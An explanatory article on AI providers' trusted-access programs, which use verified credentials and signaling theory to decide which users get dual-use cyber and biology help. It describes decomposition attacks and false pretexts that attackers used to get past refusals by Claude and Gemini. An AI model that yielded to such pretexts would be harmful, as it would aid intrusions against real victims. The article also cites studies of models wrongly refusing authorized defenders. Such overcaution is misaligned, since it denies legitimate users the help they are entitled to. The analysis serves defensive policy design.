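# Trusted-access programs: how verified credentials complement AI safeguards for dual-use capabilities

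## Why the text of a request is not enough

In a trusted-access program, an AI provider checks details such as a user's identity, employer or professional record, then relaxes some of the model's safeguards for users who pass. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, run such programs. They cover cybersecurity and biology, where people with opposite intentions often need the same help and ask for it in the same words.

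*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a user asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize. A vaccine researcher may need the answer for ordinary work, but someone planning harm with a pathogen may want it too and could ask in exactly the same words. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) gives a simpler example from software, the instruction "find vulnerabilities in my code". The user may intend to patch the flaws, report them privately to whoever maintains the software, or break into a system that runs it. The word "my" is weak evidence that the code belongs to the user, because anyone can paste in someone else's code.

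Both requests are dual-use. The answer can serve legitimate or harmful ends, so the harmfulness of the request depends on who asks and why. Wybitul places them in a "grey zone" between text that is plainly harmless and text that is plainly harmful. In the plain cases, the text is enough to decide. For example, OpenAI trained GPT‑5.3‑Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests such as stealing credentials, which requires no information about the user. In the grey zone, the researcher and the attacker differ in downstream use, meaning what they do with the model's answer. That use takes place in a laboratory or on somebody's network, after the provider has had to decide whether to answer.

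The result can be over-refusal, which is refusing a legitimate user, or under-refusal, which is answering a malicious one. Suppose, for illustration, that a hundred people send the antibody question and two of them mean harm. A rule that looks only at the text can't tell them apart. Refusing everyone turns away 98 people with good reasons to ask, answering everyone helps the two who mean harm, and refusing at random produces some of each error. Analyzing the text more closely doesn't help, because it contains no further information that would separate the two groups. Wybitul therefore distinguishes the dual-use problem from jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model past its safeguards. Even a model that nobody could jailbreak would still make at least one of these errors.

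In cybersecurity, providers have mostly chosen to refuse. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the safeguards on its generally available models as conservative and blocking most cyber work, while the company tries to reduce false alarms for people who are only writing secure code. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) describes the filters on OpenAI's commercial models similarly, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models. Biologists have a similar complaint, and OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial projects.

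Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, reviewing code, patching known issues and triaging security alerts need no verification. The blocks begin with work such as validating an exploit or running an authorized penetration test, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission. These accounts do not provide a measured rate of over-refusal. A provider can count the requests it refused, but it can't count how many of the refused users were legitimate because it didn't know who they were.

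### What existing safeguards know about the user

Refusal training teaches a model to help with harmless requests and decline harmful ones, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers steer the training. The training leaves the model's knowledge in place and changes when the model will use it. This makes the method somewhat sensitive to context, which is an advantage, but Wybitul points out that the context comes entirely from the user, through the wording of the request and the earlier turns of the chat. Some attacks invent a reassuring background, and others weaken the model's sensitivity to context over several turns. Developers could in theory train a model to take verified facts about the user into account, but Wybitul expects that the result would be more opaque and harder to adjust than the same change made outside the model.

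Classifiers are separate programs that screen the user's request, the model's answer or both, and block, reroute or flag anything in a forbidden category. Meta's Llama Guard and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are examples. Because a classifier has to run quickly, it is sometimes less capable than the model it guards, and attackers can exploit the difference with phrasing that the model understands and the classifier does not. When Wybitul wrote in 2025, deployed classifiers, like the models they guarded, judged mostly by what the user had typed. But a provider can change a classifier without retraining the model and can connect it to a check on the user's account, so classifiers are the easiest place to bring in outside information.

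The model and the safeguards around it can refuse requests independently. OpenAI gave approved defenders access to GPT‑5.6 Sol without its system-level safeguards (the classifiers and filters around the model). According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the model still declined some highly dual-use prompts, such as requests to run penetration tests on live production systems. These model-level refusals came from training, and OpenAI trained a separate model to reduce them.

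Published error rates for classifiers are averages over all traffic, most of it nowhere near the grey zone, so they are very little help in judging what a virologist or a penetration tester experiences. Wybitul cites a figure of about 0.5% of queries wrongly refused by Constitutional Classifiers. Wybitul also estimates, from a dataset of a million anonymized Claude conversations, that only about 0.85% of requests concern the biology of pathogens. (The estimate relies on keywords in topic labels, some as broad as "neuro", so the true share is probably lower.) If every wrongful refusal fell in that one field, the filter would refuse more than half of the field's questions. Nobody has shown that refusals are that concentrated.

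Providers can monitor usage over time. Anthropic's Clio analyzes large numbers of conversations while protecting the privacy of the people in them, and OpenAI announced automated monitors for signals of suspicious cyber activity when it released GPT‑5.3‑Codex. A hundred requests from one account may form a pattern that no single request reveals, and the provider can then investigate or close the account. However, the provider often acts after the model has already answered. A new account also has no history to examine, and an older account's history still consists of text that the user wrote.

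Unlearning is the most direct approach. Developers try to remove knowledge or a capability from the model after training, so that nobody can obtain it by any phrasing. The method uses no information about the user, so where it succeeds, the vaccine researcher loses the answer along with the attacker, which amounts to permanent over-refusal. Success is also hard to achieve. According to Wybitul's review of the literature, capabilities are difficult to define, to remove without damaging neighboring ones, and to trace to particular training data. Many methods mask the knowledge without removing it. Unlearning may be worth these drawbacks for material with almost no legitimate audience, but the surface proteins of viruses have a large one.

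### Harmful projects in harmless pieces

The example so far has been a single question, but a person planning harm usually has a project with several parts. Researchers call it a decomposition attack when someone replaces an openly harmful request, which a model would refuse, with a series of mundane questions that it will answer. Wybitul gives the antibody question as an example of one of these questions.

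Content checks fail here because each piece is a question that students, clinicians and engineers also ask for their own purposes, so a classifier is correct to pass it. The harm comes from combining the answers, which the user does elsewhere. To stop the project by content alone, the provider would have to refuse these questions to everyone. Under-refusal in the grey zone therefore undermines refusals outside it, and the better a model becomes at declining openly harmful requests, the more reason an attacker has to split them into pieces. Monitoring partly helps when the questions arrive through one account. But a doctoral student working through a topic in virology may ask a very similar sequence of questions, in which case the sequence is dual-use too.

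The danger this adds in practice is harder to estimate. Wybitul takes the attack from earlier work by Glukhov and colleagues and reports no experiment. Someone who splits up a project must also know which pieces matter and how they fit together, which probably excludes some of the novices whom safeguards are meant to stop. But the pieces are valuable. Wybitul cites a 2025 comparison by Götting and colleagues in which frontier models showed more tacit knowledge (practical know-how that textbooks often omit) than 94% of expert virologists, and models have improved since.

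Sorting knowledge more finely may help. A provider could assess how often people use each component of a dangerous procedure for harmless and harmful purposes, and restrict only the components used more often for harm. Wybitul concedes that this will not always work, because some harmful projects may rely entirely on knowledge that is also essential for harmless work.

### Checking the user

Anthropic has tried to get around this problem by limiting what the user can receive, which requires no new information about the user's intentions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that run one of its most capable models in the background on a fixed task and return only the result, such as a list of suggested patches. The user cannot prompt the model for an exploit. This lowers the risk for tasks that already have a product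 built around them, but a researcher doing open-ended work has questions nobody anticipated and needs the model itself. That access is still hard to make safe because cyber skills can both help and destroy, so safeguards have to be both strong and precise. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* reports that neither Anthropic nor, to the company's knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for a wide release of Anthropic's strongest cyber model.

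Trusted-access programs supply information from outside the conversation. The provider asks for a credential, a fact about the user that the provider or a third party has verified and that is much harder for a malicious person to produce than for a legitimate one. An identity check, a company registration and a professional certificate can all serve as credentials. Wybitul proposed closing sensitive categories of knowledge by default and opening each to users with the right credential. The provider then doesn't have to decide from the text of the request alone, and can answer an antibody question from one account but ask for verification when another account sends the same question.

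A credential describes a person before they receive an answer, so it can't confirm how they use the answer afterwards. A provider can test what a credential unlocks by sending the same prompts with and without it and counting the refusals, but this doesn't measure whether credential holders use the answers as they said they would.

The programs are recent. OpenAI gives no launch date for its special access for life-science institutions, but ties it to its Agent System Card, a safety report from July 2025. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI began piloting Trusted Access for Cyber. In April Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations that secure critical software access to a restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview; Tolomia (2026) reported the program's later growth in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*. Anthropic's separate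 Cyber Verification Program offered a single level of reduced safeguards on less powerful models. Also in April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced a specialized biology model. OpenAI extended access to vetted biodefense developers and US government partners on May 29, as described in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, and to eligible organizations worldwide in September. OpenAI's Daybreak program for cyber defenders started in May and gained two levels, Blue and Red, on August 10; OpenAI now calls Trusted Access for Cyber "Daybreak Access". On October 6 Anthropic reorganized its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers and merged Glasswing into it, as Help Net Security reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Two days later Anthropic (2026) added a Critical Infrastructure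 Defense Program, which provides models and on-site engineers to defenders of power grids, water systems and transportation networks. On November 5 OpenAI released GPT‑6 Cyber to selected Daybreak Red customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that all approved Red customers would get access over the following weeks, and that OpenAI had rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own safety framework, one step above the previous cyber model's "High" rating.

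## When a signal about the user carries information

A signal is anything a provider can observe about a user, such as their stated reason for a question, an email address, a passport or a professional certificate. A signal helps the provider only if legitimate users show it more often than malicious users do. The likelihood ratio is the percentage of legitimate users who show the signal divided by the percentage of malicious users who show it. If the ratio is 1, the provider learns nothing from the signal.

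The provider also needs the base rate, which is the share of malicious users among everyone who makes a given kind of request. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines the two numbers. It is simplest in terms of odds. If one user in a thousand is malicious, the odds of malice are 1 to 999, and a signal changes them as follows:

odds of malice after the signal = odds of malice before the signal ÷ likelihood ratio

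A signal with a ratio of 10 therefore turns odds of 1 to 999 into odds of 1 to 9,990.

The numbers in this example are invented. Of 100,000 users who ask a dual-use question, 100 are malicious, a base rate of 0.1%. The provider can check whether a user states a purpose, which 90% of legitimate users and, at first, 30% of malicious users do. Or it can check for a credential that 60% of legitimate users and 0.6% of malicious users hold.

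| Group of users | Legitimate | Malicious | Share malicious | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who asks | 99,900 | 100 | 0.1% | – |
| State a purpose, at first | 89,910 | 30 | 0.033% | 3 |
| State a purpose, after malicious users copy it | 89,910 | 90 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Hold the credential | 59,940 | 0.6 | 0.001% | 100 |
| Lack the credential | 39,960 | 99.4 | 0.25% | 0.4 |

At first, a stated purpose is useful because the share of malicious users is only a third as high among people who give one. Malicious users then notice that stating a purpose gets answers, and some start doing it too. Once 90% of them do, their share among people who state a purpose is back at 0.1%. They have no reason to go above 90%, because stating a purpose would count against them if they did it more often than legitimate users.

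The share of malicious users among credential holders is about a hundredth of the base rate. (The 0.6 is an average. A group of this size would usually contain either no malicious credential holders or one.) Lacking the credential is much weaker evidence of malice than holding it is of legitimacy. It raises the odds of malice about two and a half times, but more than 99% of people without the credential are still legitimate.

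### Why free claims stop working

A researcher or an attacker can type "I develop vaccines" in a few seconds. As long as legitimate users make such claims more often than attackers, the provider has a reason to treat people who make them better. If attackers want access at least as much as legitimate users do, that better treatment gives them the same reason to make the claim. More of them will do so until both groups make it equally often (a likelihood ratio of 1) and it no longer earns better treatment. A tedious form takes everyone the same effort, but it may still deter people who are only mildly interested in causing trouble.

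Economists call free, unenforceable statements cheap talk. In *Signaling Games*, a survey of the theory, Sobel (2007) argues that cheap talk carries no information when every kind of sender wants the same response. If two messages led to different responses, every sender would choose the one that led to the better response, and the receiver couldn't tell the senders apart. If workers can simply claim to be skilled, for example, all of them do, and all get the same wage. A researcher and an attacker are in the same position, since both want the model to answer.

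Unverified claims, which economists call cheap talk, can carry information when the speaker's and listener's interests overlap. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes a sender who knows a fact and a receiver who acts on the sender's report. The two want somewhat different actions; the sender may, for example, want to spend a little more on a public project than the receiver thinks is right. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behavior alone, the sender reveals only a range that contains the fact. The report is more informative when the two sides want more similar things. (Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected an error in one of the proofs, but the theorem stands.) A user who tells a model "I'm a beginner" usually has no reason to lie, because they want an explanation at the right level, but a user who claims a profession to unlock restricted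 help may have a strong reason to lie.

People are somewhat more honest than the theory predicts. In the laboratory tests of the model described in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2009), participants conveyed less information as their interests diverged, as expected, but their messages were still more truthful than the equilibrium predicts. Similarly, some attackers won't think or bother to invent a purpose, which is why the example starts at 30%. But laboratory volunteers are a poor guide to how determined attackers behave, and a provider can't easily tell when the 30% has risen to 90%.

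A signal can quickly lose value once it becomes easy to produce. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines Freelancer.com, which gave some of its workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. Access to the tool made letters fit the job posts more closely, but after its introduction, the correlation between a letter's fit and employer callbacks fell by 52%. The fall was immediate, and it was larger among experienced employers. Employers relied more on work histories instead, which a writing tool can't produce. The study measures how employers reacted, so it doesn't directly show how much less the letters revealed about the workers. Still, an AI model can now also write a convincing paragraph about someone's research in seconds.

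Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, use game theory to ask whether an AI that can't tell a defender from an attacker could still find advice that helps only the defender. In their main model, the two play a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and neither can necessarily work out their best strategy alone. The AI can, but it gives both players the same advice. Mattsson and colleagues prove that once an attacker knows the defender's best strategy, he can work out his own with relatively little computation. So if the AI always gives defenders enough help to play their best, it always gives attackers enough help too.

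A smaller game shows how much it helps to know who is asking. A treasure lies in one of two places, and a defender and an attacker each pick one to search. If only one of them picks correctly, that player gets the whole treasure. Otherwise each gets half its value, even if both pick wrongly. Without advice, each player gets half on average, and the same is true if the AI tells both where to look. If it tells only the defender, the attacker still guesses correctly half the time, so the defender gets three quarters on average.

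Not all advice needs a credential. In another of their games, some facts are useful only to the defender and others only to the attacker. The AI can publish the defender's facts, withhold the rest, and raise the defender's average payoff from one half to three quarters without checking anyone's credentials. Much ordinary security advice may be like this, but the antibody question isn't. Private advice can even hurt the defender. In a game from Mattsson and colleagues, the defender's payoff falls from 3 to 2 because the attacker knows that she now has good information and changes his plan. These are constructed cases, so they show what can happen but not how often.

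Mattsson and colleagues leave signals from users out of their proofs but discuss them afterwards. They suggest vetting users in advance, as trusted-access programs do, and having the AI ask follow-up questions that a real defender would find easier to answer. But an attacker could invent experiences or behave well for several rounds, and has an incentive to do so whenever the advice is worth more than the effort of imitating a defender.

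### What makes a signal hard to copy

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out when such a cost keeps imitators away. In his example, an employer can see applicants' education but not their productivity. Half of the applicants, say, produce 1 unit of value and the others produce 2. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but a given amount of it takes the more productive applicants half as much money, time and effort.

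The employer pays 2 to anyone with a required amount of education and 1 to everyone else, so meeting the requirement raises an applicant's wage by 1. Each unit of education costs less productive applicants 1, so they won't meet a requirement of more than one unit. It costs more productive applicants a half, so they will meet any requirement below two units. Any requirement between one and two units therefore separates the groups perfectly and confirms the employer's belief that educated applicants are more productive. If education cost both groups the same, no requirement could separate them, because each would attract either everyone or no one.

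A more demanding requirement isn't always more informative. Requirements of 1.1 units and 1.9 units both separate the groups completely, and the higher one only places a greater burden on productive applicants. A requirement can also persist without separating anyone. If employers expect half a unit or slightly less from all serious applicants, everyone gets it, because anyone who doesn't will seem unproductive, and the employer learns nothing. Some forms that AI providers ask users to complete could end up like this.

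In a trusted-access program, the reward is access to the model, and a malicious user may also face a penalty if someone catches them. Applying isn't worthwhile for the malicious user if:

chance of passing × value of access < cost of applying + expected penalty

The expected penalty is the chance of getting caught multiplied by how bad the punishment would be. The signal separates the groups only if legitimate users also find it worthwhile to apply.

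Suppose a criminal values access at $50,000 and can set up a fake security company for $2,000. If the company has a one in ten chance of passing the provider's check, an attempt is worth $5,000 on average, so the criminal will try. Now add a 1% chance of a punishment that the criminal would pay $500,000 to avoid. This adds an expected penalty of $5,000, and the total cost of $7,000 now exceeds the value of the attempt. But for someone who values access at $1 million, an attempt is worth $100,000 on average, so a total cost of $7,000 would not deter them.

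A check that keeps out petty criminals may therefore do nothing to stop a well-funded group. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) makes a similar point about a scheme that requires an identified person to sit through a waiting period for certain submissions. The wait deters people who profit from sending many low-value submissions, but not someone with a single high-value submission, unless the wait is disproportionately long.

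The burden of passing a check also depends on how often a provider repeats it. In *Flow-by-Flow*, every submission needs its own waiting period, so ten submissions require ten times as much waiting as one, even if the submitter hires other people to wait. With most credentials, a user passes one check and then uses the model many times. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), which proposes a way for websites to verify AI agents, notes that the burden of one check becomes small when an agent can spread it over many operations, so designers should consider how often to check together with how much each check permits. In the condition above, the value of access therefore includes everything a user can obtain before the next check. Checking more often increases the burden on both imitators and legitimate users.

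AI can also weaken a signal by reducing the extra effort that unqualified people need to produce it. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) models a company that sells AI help to people producing evidence of their quality. Low-quality producers save more effort by using AI than high-quality producers do, so the help is most valuable to imitators. This limits how the company can set its prices if it wants the signal to remain informative. Credentials based on written material, such as a research plan or a company website, are the most vulnerable to this kind of imitation.

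A signal can lose its value gradually. In *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, Kartik (2003) studied senders who can make statements without penalty and can also send a second kind of message that carries a penalty for misreporting. As that penalty approaches zero, the model gets arbitrarily close to ordinary cheap talk. A credential that becomes easier to forge each year likewise moves closer to cheap talk.

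The best credentials are often ones that legitimate users already have. A virologist who earned a doctorate for other reasons needs only some paperwork to use it to apply for access. An attacker without one would have to spend years earning it, or fake it. Spence notes something similar about home ownership as a signal to lenders. People could buy a house to look creditworthy, but the cost is so much greater than the gain that they don't, so lenders can treat ownership as a fixed fact about the applicant.

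A malicious virologist has the same doctorate as an honest colleague and can use it just as easily. Spence points out that a characteristic can be a signal for some jobs and useless for others, because the difficulty of acquiring it may be related to one ability and not another. The difficulty of earning a scientific qualification is related to skill, but the provider wants to know about intent. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes tests and signed evaluations for AI agents that hire one another, which work because they are harder to pass for an agent without the skill. There is no similar exam that is harder for malicious people. A qualification helps the provider mainly because few people have it and most of them use it for legitimate work. If a malicious person does gain access this way, that person is also unusually capable.

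The available credentials may also be either too easy or too hard to get. In one version of Spence's example, applicants can buy only one or three units of education. One unit isn't enough to deter the less productive applicants, and three units cost the more productive applicants more than they gain. Neither requirement separates the two groups, even though education still costs the more productive group half as much. A provider might have the same problem if its only choices were an identity check, which Wybitul puts at under $2 per user, and a government biosafety certificate that many legitimate researchers can't get.

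### How good a credential has to be

A low share of malicious users isn't enough to justify an answer if one mistake would be very costly. Let the benefit be what the world gains when a legitimate user gets an answer, and the harm be what it loses when a malicious user gets one. Both count only what the answer adds to what the user could have found elsewhere. The provider should answer if the total expected benefit exceeds the total expected harm, which comes to a simple rule:

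answer if odds of malice < benefit ÷ harm

In the earlier example, set the benefit of each legitimate answer at 1 and the harm of each malicious answer at 5,000. The threshold is then 1/5,000, or 0.02%. Answering everyone produces 99,900 in benefit and 500,000 in harm, so a provider that knows nothing about its users should refuse. Relying on stated purposes doesn't change this, even before attackers copy them, because it produces 89,910 in benefit and 150,000 in harm. Answering only credential holders is clearly worthwhile, with 59,940 in benefit and 3,000 in expected harm.

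The credential stops being good enough when about 12% of malicious users can get it. At that point there are 12 malicious holders, and the expected harm is 60,000, slightly more than the benefit. Going from 0.6% to 12% is a twentyfold increase, so this credential has a fairly large margin for error. The provider needs that margin because it will have only rough estimates of the base rate, the benefit and the harm. If the true harm is twenty times the estimate, the margin disappears, as it would if forgery became twenty times more common.

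If helping one malicious user does 5 million times as much harm as helping one legitimate user does good, the provider should refuse credential holders too. The expected harm from the 0.6 malicious holders is then 3 million, against the same benefit of 59,940. A credential would be good enough only if fewer than about one in 8,000 malicious users could get it, and few identity or employment checks are likely to be that reliable. This is why some help stays blocked in every access tier, even for thoroughly checked users.

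For less dangerous requests, a credential can make things worse for people who don't have it. If the harm is 500 times the benefit, the threshold is 0.2%. Without any check, the base rate of 0.1% is below that threshold, so the provider can answer everybody. Once the credential exists, the rate among people without it is 0.25%, so the provider refuses them under the rule. Total harm falls, but 39,960 legitimate users no longer get an answer.

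Sobel describes a more extreme case in which everyone can prove the truth about themselves. If a piano is in the room, the best pianist will play it. Anyone who declines is then probably not the best, so the next best pianist plays too, and so on until declining suggests that a person can't play at all. This inference works only if every skilled pianist has access to a piano. In the AI example, 40% of legitimate users have no credential to show because their country doesn't issue one, they work alone, or they never applied. A provider that treated a missing credential as proof of malice would therefore almost always be wrong.

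### Information the provider already has

So far the example has treated all dual-use questions alike. But a signal about the user is useful only for what it adds to what the provider already knows from the request and the user's history. A question that few legitimate people ask has a higher base rate of malicious users. If 10% of the people who ask it are malicious, the odds start at 1 to 9. A credential with a likelihood ratio of 100 lowers them to 1 to 900, or about 0.11%, which is still above the 0.02% threshold. The provider should therefore refuse this question, even from a credential holder whose more common questions it answers.

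The likelihood ratio can also change with the question. In the example, only 0.6% of all malicious users hold the credential, but those able to ask an expert question about a pathogen are more likely than other malicious users to have trained in a laboratory. If 20% of the malicious users who ask that question hold the credential, along with 90% of the legitimate ones, the ratio is only 4.5. A ratio measured across all users would make the credential look much more reliable than it is for the questions that matter most.

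Providers can't always multiply the ratios of separate signals. A stated purpose with a ratio of 3 and a credential with a ratio of 100 give a combined ratio of 300 only if, within each group, people with the credential are no more likely than others to state a purpose. If the application form asks for a purpose, every credential holder states one, so the purpose adds nothing and the ratio stays at 100.

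A long record of past behavior can add information if it is hard to fake. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews research in which reputation and repeated interaction make statements that take no effort to make more credible. An employer who has worked with someone for ten years has this kind of record. A chat history is easier to produce, and whether it helps depends on how hard it would be for an attacker to build a convincing one.

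### Screening and deterrence

A credential can reduce harm through screening, which changes who gets access, or through deterrence, which changes what people do once they have access. The likelihood ratio measures only the screening effect.

An identity check can deter misuse even if it doesn't help the provider tell malicious users from legitimate ones. Almost everyone has an identity document, whatever their intentions. If 95% of legitimate users and 95% of malicious users would pass the check, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the share of malicious users among those who pass stays at 0.1%. But the provider now knows users' names, and if half of the malicious users decide not to misuse the model because an investigator could find them, the harm falls by half. Wybitul recommends identity checks for moderately risky material mainly because they leave a record for investigators and discourage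 misuse. For high-risk material, Wybitul recommends professional certificates, which far fewer people hold.

The same check can both screen and deter. If those malicious users never apply because they refuse to give their names, the check has screened them out, and its likelihood ratio rises to 2. If they apply and then don't misuse their access, it has deterred them.

Research on conflict between states makes a similar distinction between sunk costs, which a state bears up front whatever it does later, and tying hands, which means arranging to face a penalty later if it breaks its word. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses models of this kind to study how a state developing powerful AI could convince a rival that it won't abuse its advantage. For a user of an AI model, the effort of applying is a sunk cost, while signing the terms of use under a real name ties the user's hands. Only signing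 gives a user who already has access a reason to behave well.

Deterrence depends on someone noticing the misuse and tracing it to the right person. A stolen identity defeats deterrence because the penalty falls on the victim. Zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no record of a customer's prompts and answers, removes much of the evidence. Attackers whose government protects them may have little to fear even if the provider identifies them. Screening doesn't require anyone to detect misuse, but it can't stop a malicious person who holds a genuine credential. For that person, the provider has to rely on deterrence and any remaining safeguards.

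## What stated purpose and chat history can show

Copyable context is unchecked information that a user can supply with almost no effort, such as a stated purpose, a claimed job or the earlier turns of a chat. The theory of cheap talk predicts that this information loses its value once attackers start copying it, and reports from Anthropic and Google show that some attackers already do this.

### False pretexts in documented attacks

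In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organizations and got into a handful. Claude is trained to refuse such requests, but the operators got around this by claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and presenting the attacks as defensive testing.

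The group's software also split each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning for weaknesses or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own. Most of the tools were standard open-source programs that penetration testers use, so an honest testing firm could have sent very similar requests. The main difference was that the systems' owners hadn't agreed to a test, and nobody can confirm an owner's consent from the tester's messages.

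The pretext stopped working once the attack had gone on long enough to trigger detection. Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them. By then the group had stolen data.

Google has seen similar pretexts used on its Gemini models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes an attacker linked to China who asked Gemini to find vulnerabilities on a compromised system. When Gemini declined to give details, the attacker claimed to be playing in a capture-the-flag competition, a contest for practicing hacking, and Gemini provided information that could help exploit the system. Google reports that the attacker introduced many later requests the same way over several weeks. An Iranian state-sponsored group posed as a student finishing a university project, or as someone writing a paper, while it was developing malware.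 The practice continued into 2026. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a group that presented its search for flaws in network devices as an expert security audit.

Google Threat Intelligence Group points out that the competition questions would have been harmless coming from a real player. In response to the attack, Google strengthened its classifiers and the model to refuse similar attempts. Unless the new safeguards rely on some other difference between attackers and players, they will probably refuse some players too.

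These reports show that attackers copy legitimate users' stated purposes, but they can't be used to calculate a likelihood ratio. The providers wrote them and covered only the attackers they caught. The reports don't count failed pretexts or users who made the same claims truthfully.

### What happens when defenders claim authorization

Although false claims sometimes persuade a model, *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) found that true claims can make models less helpful to honest users. The study covered 2,390 single-turn conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. All the requests came from people doing authorized defensive work. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, all released in 2024.

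The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. Campbell and colleagues also counted vague or evasive answers as refusals. The rate was highest for requests to make systems more secure, at 43.8%, followed by requests to analyze malware, at 34.3%. The models refused no requests for log analysis, which rarely involves the vocabulary of attacks.

When a student mentioned being a defender, taking part in the competition or having authorization, the refusal rate was 21.8%, compared with 11.6% for other requests. Some of that gap could arise because students felt a need to explain requests that sounded dangerous. To test this, Campbell and colleagues had a model rewrite prompts to remove the claims while keeping the technical content. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

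Campbell and colleagues' experiment with rewriting refused prompts makes it more likely that the claims themselves caused some of the refusals, but it isn't conclusive. Models can respond differently to the same prompt on different attempts, so some of these refusals might have disappeared if the researchers had sent the original prompts again, which they don't report trying. The one rewritten prompt they print also still mentions a cybersecurity challenge, so it keeps part of the original context.

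Among the study's prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", the models refused 50.0% of those with a claim of authorization and 28.7% of those without one. This is the study's most striking result but also its least reliable, because the published percentages fit a group of only about ten prompts with both features, of which the models refused five. The refusal counts are probably also too high, because Campbell and colleagues used a program that searched the answers for typical refusal phrases. In a sample of 200 answers, the program labeled 50% as refusals, while human reviewers labeled 35%.

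Campbell and colleagues suggest two plausible reasons why a true claim would backfire. A justification may draw attention to a request's sensitivity, or the models may have learned from examples of jailbreaks that people who claim authorization are often lying. The study can't establish which explanation is right.

A model that learned to distrust the claim might even be right. The published refusal rates imply that only about 6% of the students' prompts included one. Suppose 12% of attackers claim to have authorization. The likelihood ratio would then be 6 ÷ 12, or 0.5, and the claim would double the odds that a user is malicious. Most honest defenders just ask for what they need, so attackers don't have to lie very often before the claim counts against everyone who makes it. (Students in a competition may mention authorization more or less often than professionals do, so the 6% is only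 a rough guide.)

This result is compatible with the attacks that Anthropic and Google describe. With a refusal rate of 21.8%, the models still answered more than three quarters of the requests that claimed authorization. An attacker who gets a refusal can also start a new chat, tell a different story, and keep using whichever story works. A defender in the middle of an attack may not have time to experiment. A claim of authorization can therefore make refusals more common for honest users on average and still help a persistent attacker.

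The models in the study are old, and newer ones may handle these claims better. But training a model to trust the claims more would also help attackers who copy them.

### How much each kind of context costs to copy

A sentence about the user's purpose is the cheapest to copy, and an attacker can reuse it in every chat.

Uploaded documents used to be harder to fake. A penetration tester might upload a contract describing which systems the client wants tested, but an AI model can now draft a convincing contract for a client that doesn't exist, and the model reading it can check only whether it is plausible. The contract becomes much better evidence if someone contacts the client, because the evidence no longer depends only on text that anyone could paste into a chat. Anthropic tells applicants to its Cyber Verification Program to link to sources it can check independently, and warns that a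 screenshot or a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

A long, consistent conversation is harder to produce because the user has to keep a story straight and answer follow-up questions. This may expose someone who knows nothing about the subject, but it is less likely to expose a skilled attacker, who can discuss penetration testing as fluently as a professional tester because both do largely the same technical work. The attacker in Google's report kept up the competition story for weeks, and GTG-1002 automated much of the work of presenting attacks as routine requests.

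A long record of requests gives the provider more to analyze. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account from 0 to 100 for how concerning its use of AI was. The user's technical skill and the number of different attack techniques were each only weakly correlated with the rest of the score (0.28 and 0.27, where 1 is a perfect correlation). GTG-1002 received the maximum score but used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk accounts.

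The type of help an account requested was more informative. The strongest marker of a high-risk account was asking for help with lateral movement, or using one compromised machine to reach others on the same network. The 54 accounts that did this had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. However, authorized penetration testers also practice lateral movement. Guru and colleagues didn't include legitimate users for comparison, so their results help rank known attackers by risk but don't show how suspicious a provider should be of a new user who asks for the same help.

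### When account history starts to work like a credential

Months of account and payment history are the hardest kind of context to fake. A user can invent a past career in one message, but the provider records when the account opened, how regularly someone used it and whether the payments went through, so the user can't make a new account look six months old.

Like a good credential, a chat history requirement mostly burdens attackers. A security engineer who has used an account at work for six months already has the history and doesn't have to do anything extra to show it. An attacker without a history has to wait while one builds up. If the provider bans the attacker's account, the attacker loses that history and has to start again.

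Anthropic already treats time as evidence in one part of its verification program. A small penetration-testing firm without stronger proof, such as an industry accreditation, can apply with a business registration at least a year old. It also needs public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent document or client reference. The age of a registration is a better credential than the age of a chat account because Anthropic can check it with someone other than the applicant.

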